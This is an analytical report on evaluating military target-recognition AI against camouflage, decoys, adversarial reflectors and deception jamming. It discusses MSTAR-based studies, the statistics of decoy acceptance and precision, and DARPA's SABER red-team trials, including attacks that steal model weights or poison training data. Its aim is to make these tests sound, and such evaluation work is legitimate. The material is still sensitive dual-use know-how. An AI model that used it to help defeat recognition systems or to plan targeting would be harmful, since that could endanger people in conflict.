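Suppose one run is certain the image shows a tank and another is certain it shows a truck. Their average is fifty-fifty, the maximum uncertainty for two classes, but each answer on its own has no uncertainty. The difference between these two uncertainties is large, so the detector raises an alarm. If both runs had answered fifty-fifty, the difference would be zero. The measure therefore distinguishes an unfamiliar image from one that is merely ambiguous.

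Ye and colleagues tested three networks on MSTAR images with one, two or three added reflecting points. Each test set had 500 altered and 500 unaltered images. The detector flagged 81 to 92 per cent of the altered images when its threshold allowed false alarms on 20 per cent of the unaltered ones, and 66 to 86 per cent when it allowed them on 10 per cent. The system can also highlight suspicious pixels for the operator, and the 50 most suspicious in each image included 55 to 91 per cent of the added points.

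These rates look good partly because half of the images were altered. Suppose instead that 1 image in 100 is altered, and that the detector flags 80 per cent of altered images and 20 per cent of unaltered ones. Among 10,000 images, it flags 80 of the 100 altered ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 unaltered ones. Only 80 of the 2,060 alarms, or about 4 per cent, are correct. An operator who spent half a minute on each alarm would need about 17 hours to check them all.

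If *a* is the share of images that are altered, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is *aD* ÷ (*aD* + (1 − *a*)*F*). With the same detector, this gives:

| Share of images altered | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |

The stricter threshold helps only a little. With 1 image in 100 altered, 6 to 8 per cent of alarms would be true. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8 per cent for half the alarms to be true. A test with 500 unaltered images would then produce about 4 false alarms, too few to measure the rate precisely.

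The detector could still be useful for sorting images. Of the 7,940 images it doesn't flag, only 20 are altered, which is 0.25 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of all images. An operator might also check only the alarms on images that matter for a decision.

Ye and colleagues set each threshold using only 50 unaltered images. If 10 of these cause an alarm, the true false alarm rate could be from 11 to 33 per cent. They also did not test an adaptive attack, in which the added points would have to keep the network's answers consistent as well as wrong. The 81 to 92 per cent has therefore been shown only for an adversary who does not know about the detector.

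### Dependence on MSTAR

Almost all of these results come from the same few vehicles. The 2022 reflecting-point study, the Bayesian detector and the vehicle tests in *ARMOR* all use MSTAR images. Cui and colleagues modelled MSTAR vehicle types, and SAMPLE draws partly on MSTAR vehicles. *ATRNet-STAR* reports that more than half of SAR target recognition studies still rely on MSTAR. In May 2026, *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* still described the dataset as a key benchmark of the past three decades.

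Researchers keep using MSTAR because they have few alternatives. Fein-Ashley, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Classifiers for SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, explain that such data are sensitive and hard to collect, so owners seldom release them. The team compared five networks on MSTAR and two other sets, one of simulated ship wakes and one of ceramic cups scanned on the ground. A different network came first on each set, and ResNet50, the best on ship wakes, was the worst on MSTAR. Results on cups are weak evidence about tanks, but the change in ranking is a good reason not to choose a network on MSTAR results alone.

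MSTAR has particular drawbacks for deception tests. The vehicles sit in the centre of each image, so attacks on these images do not test the harder task of detecting a vehicle in a wider scene. Most of the public images also come from one grassy location. Several studies that use MSTAR may agree with one another only because of a peculiarity in these images.

Newer collections are larger and more varied. *ATRNet-STAR* offers 194,324 measured images of 40 vehicle types, compared with MSTAR's 14,557 images of 10. A team at China's National University of Defense Technology collected them from the air over nearly two years, in five kinds of scene and at depression angles from 15 to 60 degrees, with the vehicles off-centre. Methods that did well on earlier datasets performed poorly when the angle or scene changed greatly, so a tester can measure this drop in accuracy on unaltered vehicles before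 adding any deception. The images also include bounding boxes around the vehicles, so they can be used to test detectors as well as classifiers.

Another collection, FAST-Vehicle, contains airborne images of nine types of target at a resolution of 10 centimetres, taken in March and July 2022. *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) uses it to test recognition across viewing angles and collection dates. Researchers can use both sets to repeat the reflecting-point tests on vehicles and ground unrelated to MSTAR. Neither set fills the gap at the fourth level, because they vary angle, scene, radar settings and date rather than deception.

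A measured test would apply the same controls as a camouflage trial. The radar would image the same vehicle plain, with reflectors in random positions, and with the same reflectors in computed positions. The testers would fly each path at least twice over the plain vehicle, because small differences in the flight path change how the echoes combine and may change the network's output even when nothing on the ground has changed. They could also simulate every pass beforehand and compare the predicted images with the measured ones. If these disagreed even for the plain vehicle, the testers would have to correct the simulator before relying on its success rates. Real reflectors can also be placed away from any vehicle to create false radar targets, which call for different measures.

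## Testing against decoys and imitated signatures

Every object in a camouflage test is a real target, and the recogniser fails by missing or misnaming one, whereas in a decoy test it fails by reporting an object that is not a target. The test set therefore needs decoys as well as real vehicles and empty scenes. Testers also need to label each decoy's location. Otherwise, reports of a plastic tank and a rock both count as ordinary false alarms, and testers cannot tell whether the decoys worked.

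### Acceptance, rejection and precision

The decoy acceptance rate is the share of decoys that the recogniser reports as targets, and the decoy rejection rate is the rest. Precision is the share of reported targets that are real. A decoy tank reported as a truck still counts as accepted, because the operator gets a military target that does not exist. A decoy that the recogniser correctly assigns to a "decoy" class counts as rejected.

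Suppose a recogniser reports 90 per cent of real vehicles and 30 per cent of decoys. With 100 of each, it makes 90 true reports and 30 false ones, so its precision is 90/120, or 75 per cent. With 300 decoys, it makes 90 true reports and 90 false ones, and its precision is 50 per cent. In general,

precision = *D* ÷ (*D* + *rA*)

where *D* is the detection rate on real vehicles, *A* is the decoy acceptance rate and *r* is the number of decoys per real vehicle.

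| Decoys per 100 real vehicles | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 15 | 86% |
| 100 | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| 300 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 300 | 23% |

The recogniser is equally good in every row, so a precision figure can't be interpreted unless the tester states the ratio of decoys to targets. Publishing *D* and *A* is better still, because buyers can then work out the precision for the ratio they expect. False reports on empty ground lower precision further. With 100 decoys and 20 such reports, precision would be 90/140, or 64 per cent.

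The ratio of decoys to real targets in a war is hard to know in advance. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that unarmed decoys made up half of the drones in Russian raids on Ukraine. No such figure exists for plastic decoy tanks.

The acceptance rate is also uncertain. If 30 out of 100 decoys deceive the recogniser, the Wilson interval for that rate runs from 22 to 40 per cent. With three decoys per vehicle, this uncertainty alone means the precision could be anywhere from 43 to 58 per cent. Testers would learn much less from a hundred photographs of one inflatable tank than from a hundred different decoys.

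A recogniser can also have a high rejection rate because it misses most targets, real or fake. If it reports 30 per cent of decoys and 30 per cent of real vehicles at 500 metres, it rejects 70 per cent of the decoys but cannot tell them from real vehicles. Testers should give the reporting rates for both decoys and real vehicles at every distance.

Maurin hypothesizes that even a decoy that is eventually rejected may do harm by first using up an analyst's attention or the classifier's capacity. This is easy to test by filming the same real vehicles with no decoys nearby, then with 10, then with 50. If the detection rate on the real vehicles drops, the decoys are probably taking their places on the detector's limited list of candidates.

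### The same ground for real vehicles and decoys

Armies keep real tanks on training ranges, and a manufacturer may photograph its decoys in a field behind the factory. If testers use both sets of pictures unaltered, the recogniser can tell tanks from decoys by the ground around them. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* cites an experiment on radar images in which removing the ground around the vehicles cut a classifier's accuracy from 98 to 33 per cent. Hiding the vehicles instead had only a slightly larger effect, cutting accuracy to 27 per cent.

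Testers can fix this by photographing each place three times from the same positions: empty, with the decoy, and with the real vehicle. Tracks in the mud need the same care, since only a real tank leaves them, not an inflatable one. If testers decide that tracks are a fair clue, they should vary them deliberately.

### Few public trials

Published quantitative trials of purpose-built decoys are hard to find. No paper title mentions decoys in SPIE's *Target and Background Signatures XI* (2025), the proceedings of a conference on this kind of measurement. The session on AI and counter-AI covers adversarial patches and atmospheric effects.

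The closest trial comes from Fuzhou University in China. In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a drone to photograph metal and plastic tanks, metal and plastic missile vehicles, and a jeep. The vehicles appear to have been scale models. One camera recorded heat, one recorded 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light, and one recorded polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate, which depends on the surface that reflected them. Assuming they were square, the vehicles were only about 26 to 39 pixels across in the images.

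The researchers trained a YOLOv5 detector for each camera. They compared using each detector alone, stacking all the images into one input, and having the three detectors vote. Recall is the share of objects that the system found and named correctly.

| Input | Precision | Recall | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation only | 92% | 62% | 0.77 |
| Heat only | 87% | 52% | 0.73 |
| Narrow bands only | 92% | 59% | 0.76 |
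| All three, stacked | 92% | 64% | 0.78 |
| All three, voting | 90% | 70% | 0.83 |

Voting found more objects, but its reports were no more likely to be right. The table does not show how often the system mistook a plastic tank for a metal one, which is the most important number for a decoy test. The mAP score does not separate that mistake from missing the tank altogether, because both lower it. The trial also counted plastic vehicles as targets to find, so a high score does not mean that the system would have ignored them.

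The difference between metal and plastic may not carry over to real vehicles either. The heat camera missed a metal tank in one example, and the researchers attribute this to the metal surface, which gives off little infrared radiation. A real tank may give off more because it is painted and has an engine.

Radar researchers have more experience with confusers, which are real vehicles that resemble a target but are of no interest. *Discriminative models for robust image classification*, a 2016 study using MSTAR images, measured rejection of confuser vehicles and of empty ground in separate experiments. Decoy tests should also measure the two separately, because a recogniser may reject empty ground easily and still accept every lookalike.

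In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) divided vehicles into ten target types, three confuser types included in the training data, and other confusers that appeared only in the test. They trained the networks to respond strongly to targets and weakly to confusers, and the system rejected any image whose response fell below a threshold.

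The best measure of separation was 0.95, for 25 networks trained on simulated images plus 250 real ones. This means that a randomly chosen target would get a stronger response than a randomly chosen confuser 95 per cent of the time. The same 25 networks named 92 per cent of targets correctly when the test contained only targets. Overall accuracy was 74 per cent when the test also contained confusers that the system had to reject, largely because it reported many of them as one of two target types.

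Flynn and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the share of confusers rejected minus the share of targets wrongly rejected, which gives the two rates equal weight. If decoys outnumber targets ten to one, a stricter threshold would make the operator's reports more reliable but would also cause more missed targets. A tester who expects a different ratio of decoys to targets has to choose the threshold again.

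None of this predicts how often a system will accept built decoys. A good decoy copies one particular target and could be harder to reject than an unrelated truck, while a cheap plastic one that reflects little radar could be much easier. The distinction between familiar and unfamiliar types still applies to decoys. Maurin expects a new decoy to work best when first used, before the other side has trained on confirmed examples. Testers should therefore keep at least one type of decoy out of the training data and report its acceptance rate separately.

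### Grading a decoy's fidelity

A system that rejects 90 per cent of decoys may have been tested against excellent replicas or crude plywood ones. Testers therefore need to report how well the decoys imitated each property of the real target. A simple scale might look like this.

| Property | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Wrong from most angles | Right from one direction | Like a real vehicle from every tested angle |
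| Heat | Same temperature as the ground | Warmer than the ground, but evenly | Warm and cool areas as on a real vehicle |
| Radar return | Far too weak or too strong | Right overall strength | Bright points change with angle as a real vehicle's do |
| Movement | Never moves | Changes place between flights | Moves at realistic speeds |

The aircraft outlines that Russian forces have painted on the ground at their bases would get a 1 for shape and a 0 for everything else. Russia's Gerbera and Parodiya decoy drones would score well on radar return and movement. Maurin says their radar signature is close enough to an armed Shahed drone's for defenders to treat them as a threat.

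Testers need to grade a decoy's realism by measuring it and several real vehicles with the same sensors at the same distances, not by whether it deceives the recogniser. If they call a decoy realistic because it deceived the recogniser, the finding that realistic decoys deceive the recogniser is true by definition.

Testers cannot rely on advertising or news reports in place of measurements. In *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, Brüggmann (2026) reports that Russia has imported about 110 million euros' worth of inflatable aircraft, tanks and other equipment, mostly from China. According to the article, these full-size models can imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and deceive radar. The article gives no measurements, so a tester could not use it to grade the decoys.

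Once the decoys have grades, testers can find out which property the recogniser depends on. They film one decoy with its heat source on and then off, changing nothing else. If the acceptance rate falls from 60 to 20 per cent, the recogniser depends heavily on heat. If it stays at 60, the thermal camera is contributing little.

### Checking one sensor against another

A decoy that looks right may be cold, or it may be warm but return the wrong radar echo. Combining sensors should expose such inconsistencies, but this depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a camera reports 90 per cent of real vehicles and 60 per cent of decoys as vehicles, and a thermal imager reports 80 and 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, the combinations give the following rates.

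| Rule | Real vehicles reported | Decoys accepted | Precision with 3 decoys per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 90% | 60% | 33% |
| Thermal only | 80% | 20% | 57% |
| Either sensor is enough | 98% | 68% | 32% |
| Both must agree | 72% | 12% | 67% |

Requiring both sensors to agree gives the most reliable reports but loses more than a quarter of the real vehicles. Assuming that the sensors err independently is also optimistic, because a well-made decoy is likely to deceive both. If every decoy that the thermal imager accepts also deceives the camera, the combined system accepts 20 per cent of decoys and its precision falls to 55 per cent. This is slightly lower than the precision of the thermal imager alone, and the combined system also finds fewer real vehicles.

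Testers therefore have to measure the two sensors' combined performance rather than calculate it. They need some decoys that imitate the target in only one sensor and others that imitate it in both. A system that works by spotting inconsistency between the sensors should reject the first kind much more often than the second.

The voting system in the Fuzhou trial pairs detections only if they have the same class, so it could discard the evidence that exposes an inconsistent decoy. If the polarisation detector reported a metal tank and the heat detector reported a plastic one, the system would treat these as two unsupported sightings and drop each one unless its score was above 0.75. The operator would usually get no report, which is a kind of rejection, but would not learn that the detectors had disagreed. A tester should check whether the system can show such conflicts.

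Another check is whether a target moves like what it appears to be. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) tested this on a drone boat carrying explosives but disguised as harmless, the reverse of a decoy. A camera assigns the boat a class, radar measures its track, and the software raises an alarm if a boat of that class would rarely move that way. For a pleasure boat, the limits were a speed of 21.9 knots and a closing rate (how fast the boat nears the protected site) of 10.9 knots.

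Reifschneider had no recordings of real attacks, so the tests replaced the last part of ordinary boats' recorded tracks with a simulated attack. When the boat headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots, the closing-rate check caught 94 to 95 per cent of attacks and the speed check caught about 12 per cent. The closing-rate check still caught 90 to 91 per cent when every class of boat had the same limit, which made the camera's classification irrelevant. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from measuring the motion, not from comparing the two sensors. Any test of a combined system needs a similar run with one sensor's information removed.

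Reifschneider also tested the checks against an attacker who knew about them. A boat that travelled at 20 knots but steered 60 degrees off the direct line closed at only about 10 knots, and the two checks together flagged 27 per cent of these approaches. The detour takes longer, which may help a defender. On real traffic, the two checks raised false alarms on 4.9 per cent of all approaches and 12.3 per cent of those by pleasure boats. The data came from ships' broadcast position reports rather than from radar, whose tracks would be noisier.

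For land decoys, the equivalent question is whether a vehicle that never moves is a fake. Plenty of real ones stay parked for days.

### False echoes and false tracks

An adversary can also create a false radar target without building an object, by transmitting signals that resemble echoes. *AWSPNet* (2025), a study of radar recognition under jamming, divides this deception jamming into two main categories. Dense false targets add many echoes, which give the recogniser a long list of candidates at places where nothing exists. In pull-off, a false echo starts at the real target and gradually moves away in distance, speed or both. If the radar follows the false echo, the recogniser examines the wrong place.

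Testers need different measures for dense false targets and for pull-off. For dense false targets, they can use the decoy acceptance rate, the number of false tracks per minute and the share of real targets that drop off the target list. Pull-off may leave the number of targets on the screen correct but make their positions wrong, so testers should record how often the radar loses the real target, how large the position error becomes and how long recovery takes.

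According to *AWSPNet*, the false signal usually arrives from an angle close to the real target's, so direction is a poor way to tell them apart. A simulation that placed the transmitter far to one side would make the test too easy.

The matched control is the same radar recording without the false echoes. Testers who add the echoes by computer know exactly when and where each one appears, which makes scoring simple, but the result depends on the simulator. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025), a survey of defences, cites some methods that recognise the kind of jamming and others that separate false targets from real ones. A buyer needs to know which of these abilities a score measures, because software could identify the jamming correctly every time and still leave many false tracks on the screen.

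In a synthetic aperture radar image, an added signal casts no shadow. A careful person might notice that, but a network may recognise a vehicle without one. In one MSTAR experiment cited in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, the vehicle's own echoes, without shadow or background, were enough for 97.2 per cent accuracy. Testers can check whether a recogniser relies on shadows by erasing them from images of real vehicles. If its outputs hardly change, it probably won't reject a false vehicle for lacking a shadow.

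Lone reflectors on the ground seem to be weak decoys by comparison. In the RAND radar simulation, scattering them at random did not change the detector's mAP, so the detector can't have reported many of them as vehicles with high confidence.

### Real vehicles that look false

A system that reports nothing rejects every decoy but also misses every real target. Less extreme versions of this failure are a real danger, because a system tuned to dismiss odd-looking tanks may dismiss a real tank with a missing wheel, a tarpaulin over the turret or a home-made cage on top. Testers should run the same images with decoy rejection switched off and on, and compare how many decoys and real targets the system reports each time.

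| Object | Reported, rejection off | Reported, rejection on |
|---|---|---|
| Intact vehicles | 95% | 90% |
| Damaged but working vehicles | 80% | 45% |
| Vehicles under nets | 70% | 40% |
| Decoys | 70% | 30% |

On intact vehicles and decoys alone, the rejection step performs well, removing more than half of the false reports while lowering detection by 5 points. But it also loses nearly half of the damaged and covered vehicles, which may be most of the vehicles near a front line. Testers also have to decide beforehand what counts as a real target. A burnt-out tank is a real vehicle, for example, but few commanders would want to fire a missile at it.

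*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) compares photographs of seven types of military vehicle under foliage, nets and multispectral covers (which hide a vehicle from several sensors at once) with 190 photographs of the same types uncovered. Most are close-ups from ground level, so they can be used to test whether the recogniser still accepts a covered vehicle as real, but not whether a drone could find it.

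Thermal checks can fail in the same way, since a tank that has stood all night with its engine off is as cold as a plastic one, so the test set should include cold real vehicles. An adversary may also make real equipment look fake so that a system that screens for decoys rejects it.

Decoys can also draw attention away from real equipment. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)*, from December 2026, describes conspicuous dummy weapons standing near real ones that were much better hidden. If the software correctly marks the area as a decoy site and the operator moves on, the dummy has still protected the real weapons. Some test scenes should therefore contain both, and testers should separately report the detection rate for real vehicles near a decoy.

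### Decoys in Ukraine

War reports show that armies use decoys and that people sometimes attack them. On whether decoys deceive recognition software, they are close to silent.

In November 2026, footage appeared of mannequins in military gear beside roads in Russian-occupied Ukraine. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) says that the mannequins imitated the mobile teams that shoot down drones. Analysts at Exilenova+, the Telegram channel that published the footage, called this "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones", which is a reasonable guess. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, says only that AI could mistake a mannequin for a soldier. Neither report describes a drone attacking one.

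Evidence of attacks on decoys is a little better. TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals...* (2025) mentions a suspected Russian strike on a Ukrainian replica of an air defence system. It also describes a US Army exercise in Germany in which a brigade put inflatable guns next to transmitters that imitated an artillery unit's radio signals. The opposing force detected the signals, sent a drone or a scout to confirm the guns, and fired at the decoys three times.

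That is good evidence that the deception worked on the opposing force as a whole. But the account omits how many decoys the force examined and ignored, so we can't calculate an acceptance rate. It also doesn't mention any recognition software, and as far as anyone can tell, people looked at the drone's pictures and were deceived.

In *Like Moths to a False Flame*, Dolan (2025), a US Army intelligence trainer, judges a deception by what the enemy does in response. That is the right standard for a commander, but a tester of target recognition needs to know where the error happened. At the US National Training Center, radio sensors find a likely command post, a drone confirms it, and a targeting cell passes it to the artillery. If a shell lands on a decoy, the mistake could have happened at any of these stages.

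Maurin's October 2026 account describes a fake radio call that Maurin made at Pokrovsk in January 2025, pretending to be in a trench that the Russians might already have held. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person leaving a bunker to check it. The call deceived people, but Maurin acknowledges that "the effect on automated classifiers is my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin's company develops decoys, so this admission runs against the author's commercial interest and deserves some weight.

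The decoy drones are a harder case because firing at one does not prove that a person or program mistook it for an armed drone. A crew may suspect a decoy and fire anyway because the risk of being wrong is too high. Defenders have treated these decoys as threats, and an interceptor missile can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, while a decoy costs less than $10,000.

To show that a decoy had fooled software rather than a pilot, an army would need the recogniser's log from the flight and later proof that the object was a decoy. The log would have to include the image, class, score and software version, recorded before any person confirmed the target. Both armies may well have such records, but neither has published them.

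## Field trials with a red team

A field trial measures whether the drone or vehicle carrying the recogniser can still do its job, whereas an image test measures how often the recogniser finds a truck in a set of pictures. In the field, the sensor moves, the software follows objects from frame to frame and may compare data from several sensors, and a person may overrule the software. A red team acts as the adversary by setting up the deceptions, and it can improve them between runs.

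The best-documented programme of red-team field trials is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which DARPA launched in March 2025. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can look inside the model, so the results may not hold in military operations.

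### From frames to missions

Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres a second towards a truck that comes within range at 400 metres. The approach lasts 20 seconds and, at 30 frames a second, produces 600 frames. With striped paint on the truck, the software detects it in 30 per cent of frames instead of 90, which would be a terrible result in an image test.

The difference may have little effect on whether the drone finds the truck. Suppose the drone needs one second of detections to start tracking, and errors cluster so strongly that each second is either all good or all bad. If 30 per cent of seconds are good, the probability that all 20 seconds of an approach are bad is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08 per cent. The drone would therefore find the striped truck on more than 99.9 per cent of approaches, on average about two seconds later than a plain one.

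That result depends on how long the errors last. If the stripes work from the side but not from the front, and the drone keeps the same angle throughout its approach, they may hide the truck for the whole approach or not at all. The software would still find the truck in 30 per cent of all frames, but the drone would succeed on only 30 per cent of its approaches.

A small drop in detections can also ruin a mission. Suppose the software misses the truck in only 30 of the 600 frames, or 5 percentage points, but those frames are consecutive and come as the truck passes an inflatable decoy. If the software drops a track after half a second without a detection, it may pick up the decoy after this one-second gap and send the drone to the wrong object.

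False detections can be just as harmful as missed ones. If a self-driving vehicle stops for 20 seconds whenever its software reports an obstacle, one false report per minute of driving cuts its average speed by a quarter, because it now takes 80 seconds to cover the distance it used to cover in 60. At 30 frames per second, that is an error in one frame out of 1,800.

Testers can find out where missions fail by logging how far each one gets. In a hypothetical trial, a drone flies 20 missions against a plain truck and 20 against a striped one, and an operator has to confirm each target.

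| Stage | Plain truck | Striped truck |
|---|---|---|
| Truck enters the camera's view | 20 | 20 |
| Software tracks the truck | 19 | 14 |
| Operator confirms it as a target | 18 | 12 |
| Drone completes the mission | 18 | 12 |

Six more missions failed against the striped truck. The software caused five of these failures, and the operator caused the sixth by rejecting one more correct report. The overall success rates of 90 and 60 per cent do not show how the failures divide between software and operator.

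Even a gap of 30 points is weak evidence with so few missions. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small samples, gives about a 6 per cent chance of a difference at least this unlikely if the stripes had no effect. Extra frames from the same flights don't strengthen the evidence, because each mission gives only one result.

Simulation can help testers decide which missions to fly. *White paper* (2026), which examines how civilian research could serve defence, suggests using automated searches in simulation to find failures caused by poor GPS signals or adversarial patterns. Finding them this way costs far less than discovering them in the field. The paper describes jamming, spoofing and sensor denial as next steps for this method.

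### What the operator changes

An operator can save a mission when the software fails. Suppose the software follows a decoy on 8 of 20 missions and the operator notices in time to correct it on 6 of them. The mission success rate is 90 per cent, but without the operator it would have been 60 per cent. A commander who knew only the 90 per cent figure might give each operator ten drones to supervise and lose most of the benefit. Testers should therefore log every intervention and repeat some missions with the operator supervising as many drones as they would in combat.

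SABER includes this human element. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) told bidders that the red team would be judged by its effect on the system and on the decisions of "a human on-the-loop". A human on the loop supervises the system and can step in, whereas a human in the loop must approve its actions beforehand.

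Operators in a trial know that a red team is trying to deceive them, so they may be more suspicious than soldiers on an ordinary day. Suspicious operators catch more decoys but also reject more real targets that look odd. Testers can reduce the problem by mixing missions with and without deception in random order and not telling the operator which is which. The missions without deception also serve as matched controls.

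Recording how long each decision takes also helps, because even a decoy that the operator rejects can give a real truck time to drive away. An operator who has dealt with several false reports in the morning may dismiss a true one in the afternoon, so the order of missions should vary between operators.

### SABER's two exercises

DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), is the most detailed public description of SABER. It describes a planned 24-month programme with two exercises, one for a ground vehicle and one for a drone.

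| | Ground exercise | Drone exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving off-road vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Task | Drive to a set position | Reconnaissance or strike |
| Main measure | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imager, GPS, radar and lidar (laser ranging) | Camera and thermal imager |
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| Planned location | Seattle | West Point, New York |

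Each exercise lasts nine months and has four week-long experiments, in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The red team sets a baseline in the first experiment using only existing tools. In the other three, it uses tools that contractors have built for the programme.

Three groups take part. A government team plays the adversary in the field and evaluates the results. Several contractors supply it with attack methods, which another contractor combines into a single toolkit. The "blue" teams own the systems under test and provide access to them. The ground vehicle may come from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving. One bidder's question assumed it did, and DARPA did not correct this. RACER held its final experiment at Fort Irwin in California.

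The red team can use physical objects, computed patterns, hacking and electronic warfare (signals that disturb the sensors). In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, says that earlier work focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. The exercises include a system for retraining the models, so the red team can try to plant misleading examples in the training data, though DARPA has not promised that the blue team will train on those examples.

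Every attack has to work through the AI. The red team may hack into the vehicle to copy the model's weights or alter its camera images, but it may not hack the steering directly. Without this rule, an ordinary cyberattack could stop the vehicle without testing how well the AI withstands deception.

DARPA also told a bidder that the red team would need to consider effects on multiple sensors. The bidder had asked whether defeating one would be enough, or whether DARPA would run tests with only one switched on. Using several sensors makes the trial more realistic but its results harder to interpret. If a printed pattern fails to slow the vehicle, the camera may have recognised the object correctly, or lidar data may have overridden the camera's error. A few extra runs with the lidar off would distinguish the two.

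### Speed and mission success

Neither exercise uses recognition accuracy as its main measure. The call lists target recognition among the military tasks the exercises might cover, but a ground vehicle navigating to a set position mainly has to recognise terrain and obstacles. The drone exercise is more relevant, because a drone on a reconnaissance or strike mission has to find a target.

Even there, it is hard to judge the recogniser from mission success. If a drone returns without finding its target, the recogniser may have missed it in the video, or the drone may have flown to the wrong valley. To judge target recognition from SABER's results, evaluators will need the recogniser's log from each flight and the true positions of the targets.

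Average speed doesn't reliably show whether a deception has worked. A vehicle may slow down because it reports an obstacle that isn't there, because it has lost its position, or because it has correctly detected that something is wrong. If a deception hides a ditch, the vehicle will drive towards it faster than before, and the attack will appear to have failed until the crash. Bastian lists vehicle safety among the things that the red team could affect indirectly, so the trials should count collisions and emergency stops alongside speed.

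### An opponent who learns

A fixed set of deceptions becomes less informative once developers have prepared for it. A red team that returns after two or three months can drop what failed, improve what nearly worked and try something new, as an enemy would. Under SABER's rules, the red team learns from each assessment but has no back-and-forth with the blue team during the experiments.

How much feedback the red team should get depends on the enemy it represents. Soldiers who paint a truck may see whether a drone attacks it, but they never see the recogniser's score. If the red team receives the score after every run, it can make small changes and keep those that lower the score, much as a computed attack does. A realistic trial would limit the team's feedback to what someone on the ground could observe.

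DARPA plans to test all four access levels, from white-box to hidden-box. According to its call, the red team will receive no passwords or model weights before an attack. The team may therefore have to steal the weights to reach white-box access, unless the organisers hand them over for some runs. The order of the runs also matters, because a team that has examined the model's weights in one run will not behave like an uninformed adversary in the next. Testers can start with hidden-box access and add information step by step, but then the team also gains practice with each step. Using separate teams would avoid both problems but cost more.

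The red team's practice also complicates SABER's central comparison. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to bidders, hypothesizes that a red team with the new tools can assess systems more effectively than a team without them. But the plan compares the same team's results in month 1 with its later results. By month 9, the team will have the new tools, but it will also know the vehicle and the site much better, and the weather will have changed.

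The vehicle being tested may change between trials. Making the systems more robust is outside SABER's scope, but DARPA expects the red team to share feedback with the blue teams, which could use it to repair weaknesses. The red team's results might then get worse even as its skill improves.

A simple remedy is to repeat the month 1 attack in every later experiment. Suppose, using invented figures, that this attack slows the vehicle by 10 per cent in month 1 and by 20 per cent in month 9, when the new attack slows it by 30 per cent. Half of the apparent 20-point improvement then does not come from the new tools. Software versions should also stay fixed within each experiment, and any repaired version should be tested separately.

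### A score for the red team

DARPA combines damage, time and cost into one number, which it calls AI red team effectiveness:

R = 1 ÷ (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

Here P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle averages 5 metres a second normally and 4 under attack, P is 0.8. T is the time the red team needs to create and deliver the attack, and C is the cost. The organisers scale T and C to between 0 and 1, using a method they choose after the baseline experiment. The weights θP, θT and θC add up to 1 and reflect how much each item matters. A red team improves its score by doing more damage, working faster or spending less. DARPA aims to raise R above the baseline by 10 per cent in month 3, 20 per cent in month 6 and 40 per cent in month 9.

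Suppose the weights, which are invented here, are 0.5 for P and 0.25 each for T and C, and that at the baseline P is 0.8 and T and C are both 0.6. The sum in brackets is 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.7, so R is 1.43. If P then falls to 0.6 and T and C fall to 0.4, the sum is 0.5 and R is 2.0, exactly 40 per cent higher. The red team could also reach 2.0 with very different values of P, T and C.

| What changes | P | T and C | R |
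|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.43 |
| More damage, less time and cost | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| More damage only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Less time and cost only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| No attack at all | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The last row shows a flaw in the scoring. A red team that does nothing causes no damage, but it also takes no time and costs nothing, so with these weights it meets the 40 per cent goal. An attack scores better than doing nothing only if θP × (1 − P) is greater than θT·T + θC·C. DARPA could choose weights that make doing nothing unlikely to score better than an attack. With weights of 0.8 for P and 0.1 each for T and C, the baseline attack scores 1.32 and doing nothing scores 1.25. Requiring a minimum amount of damage before calculating R would be safer.

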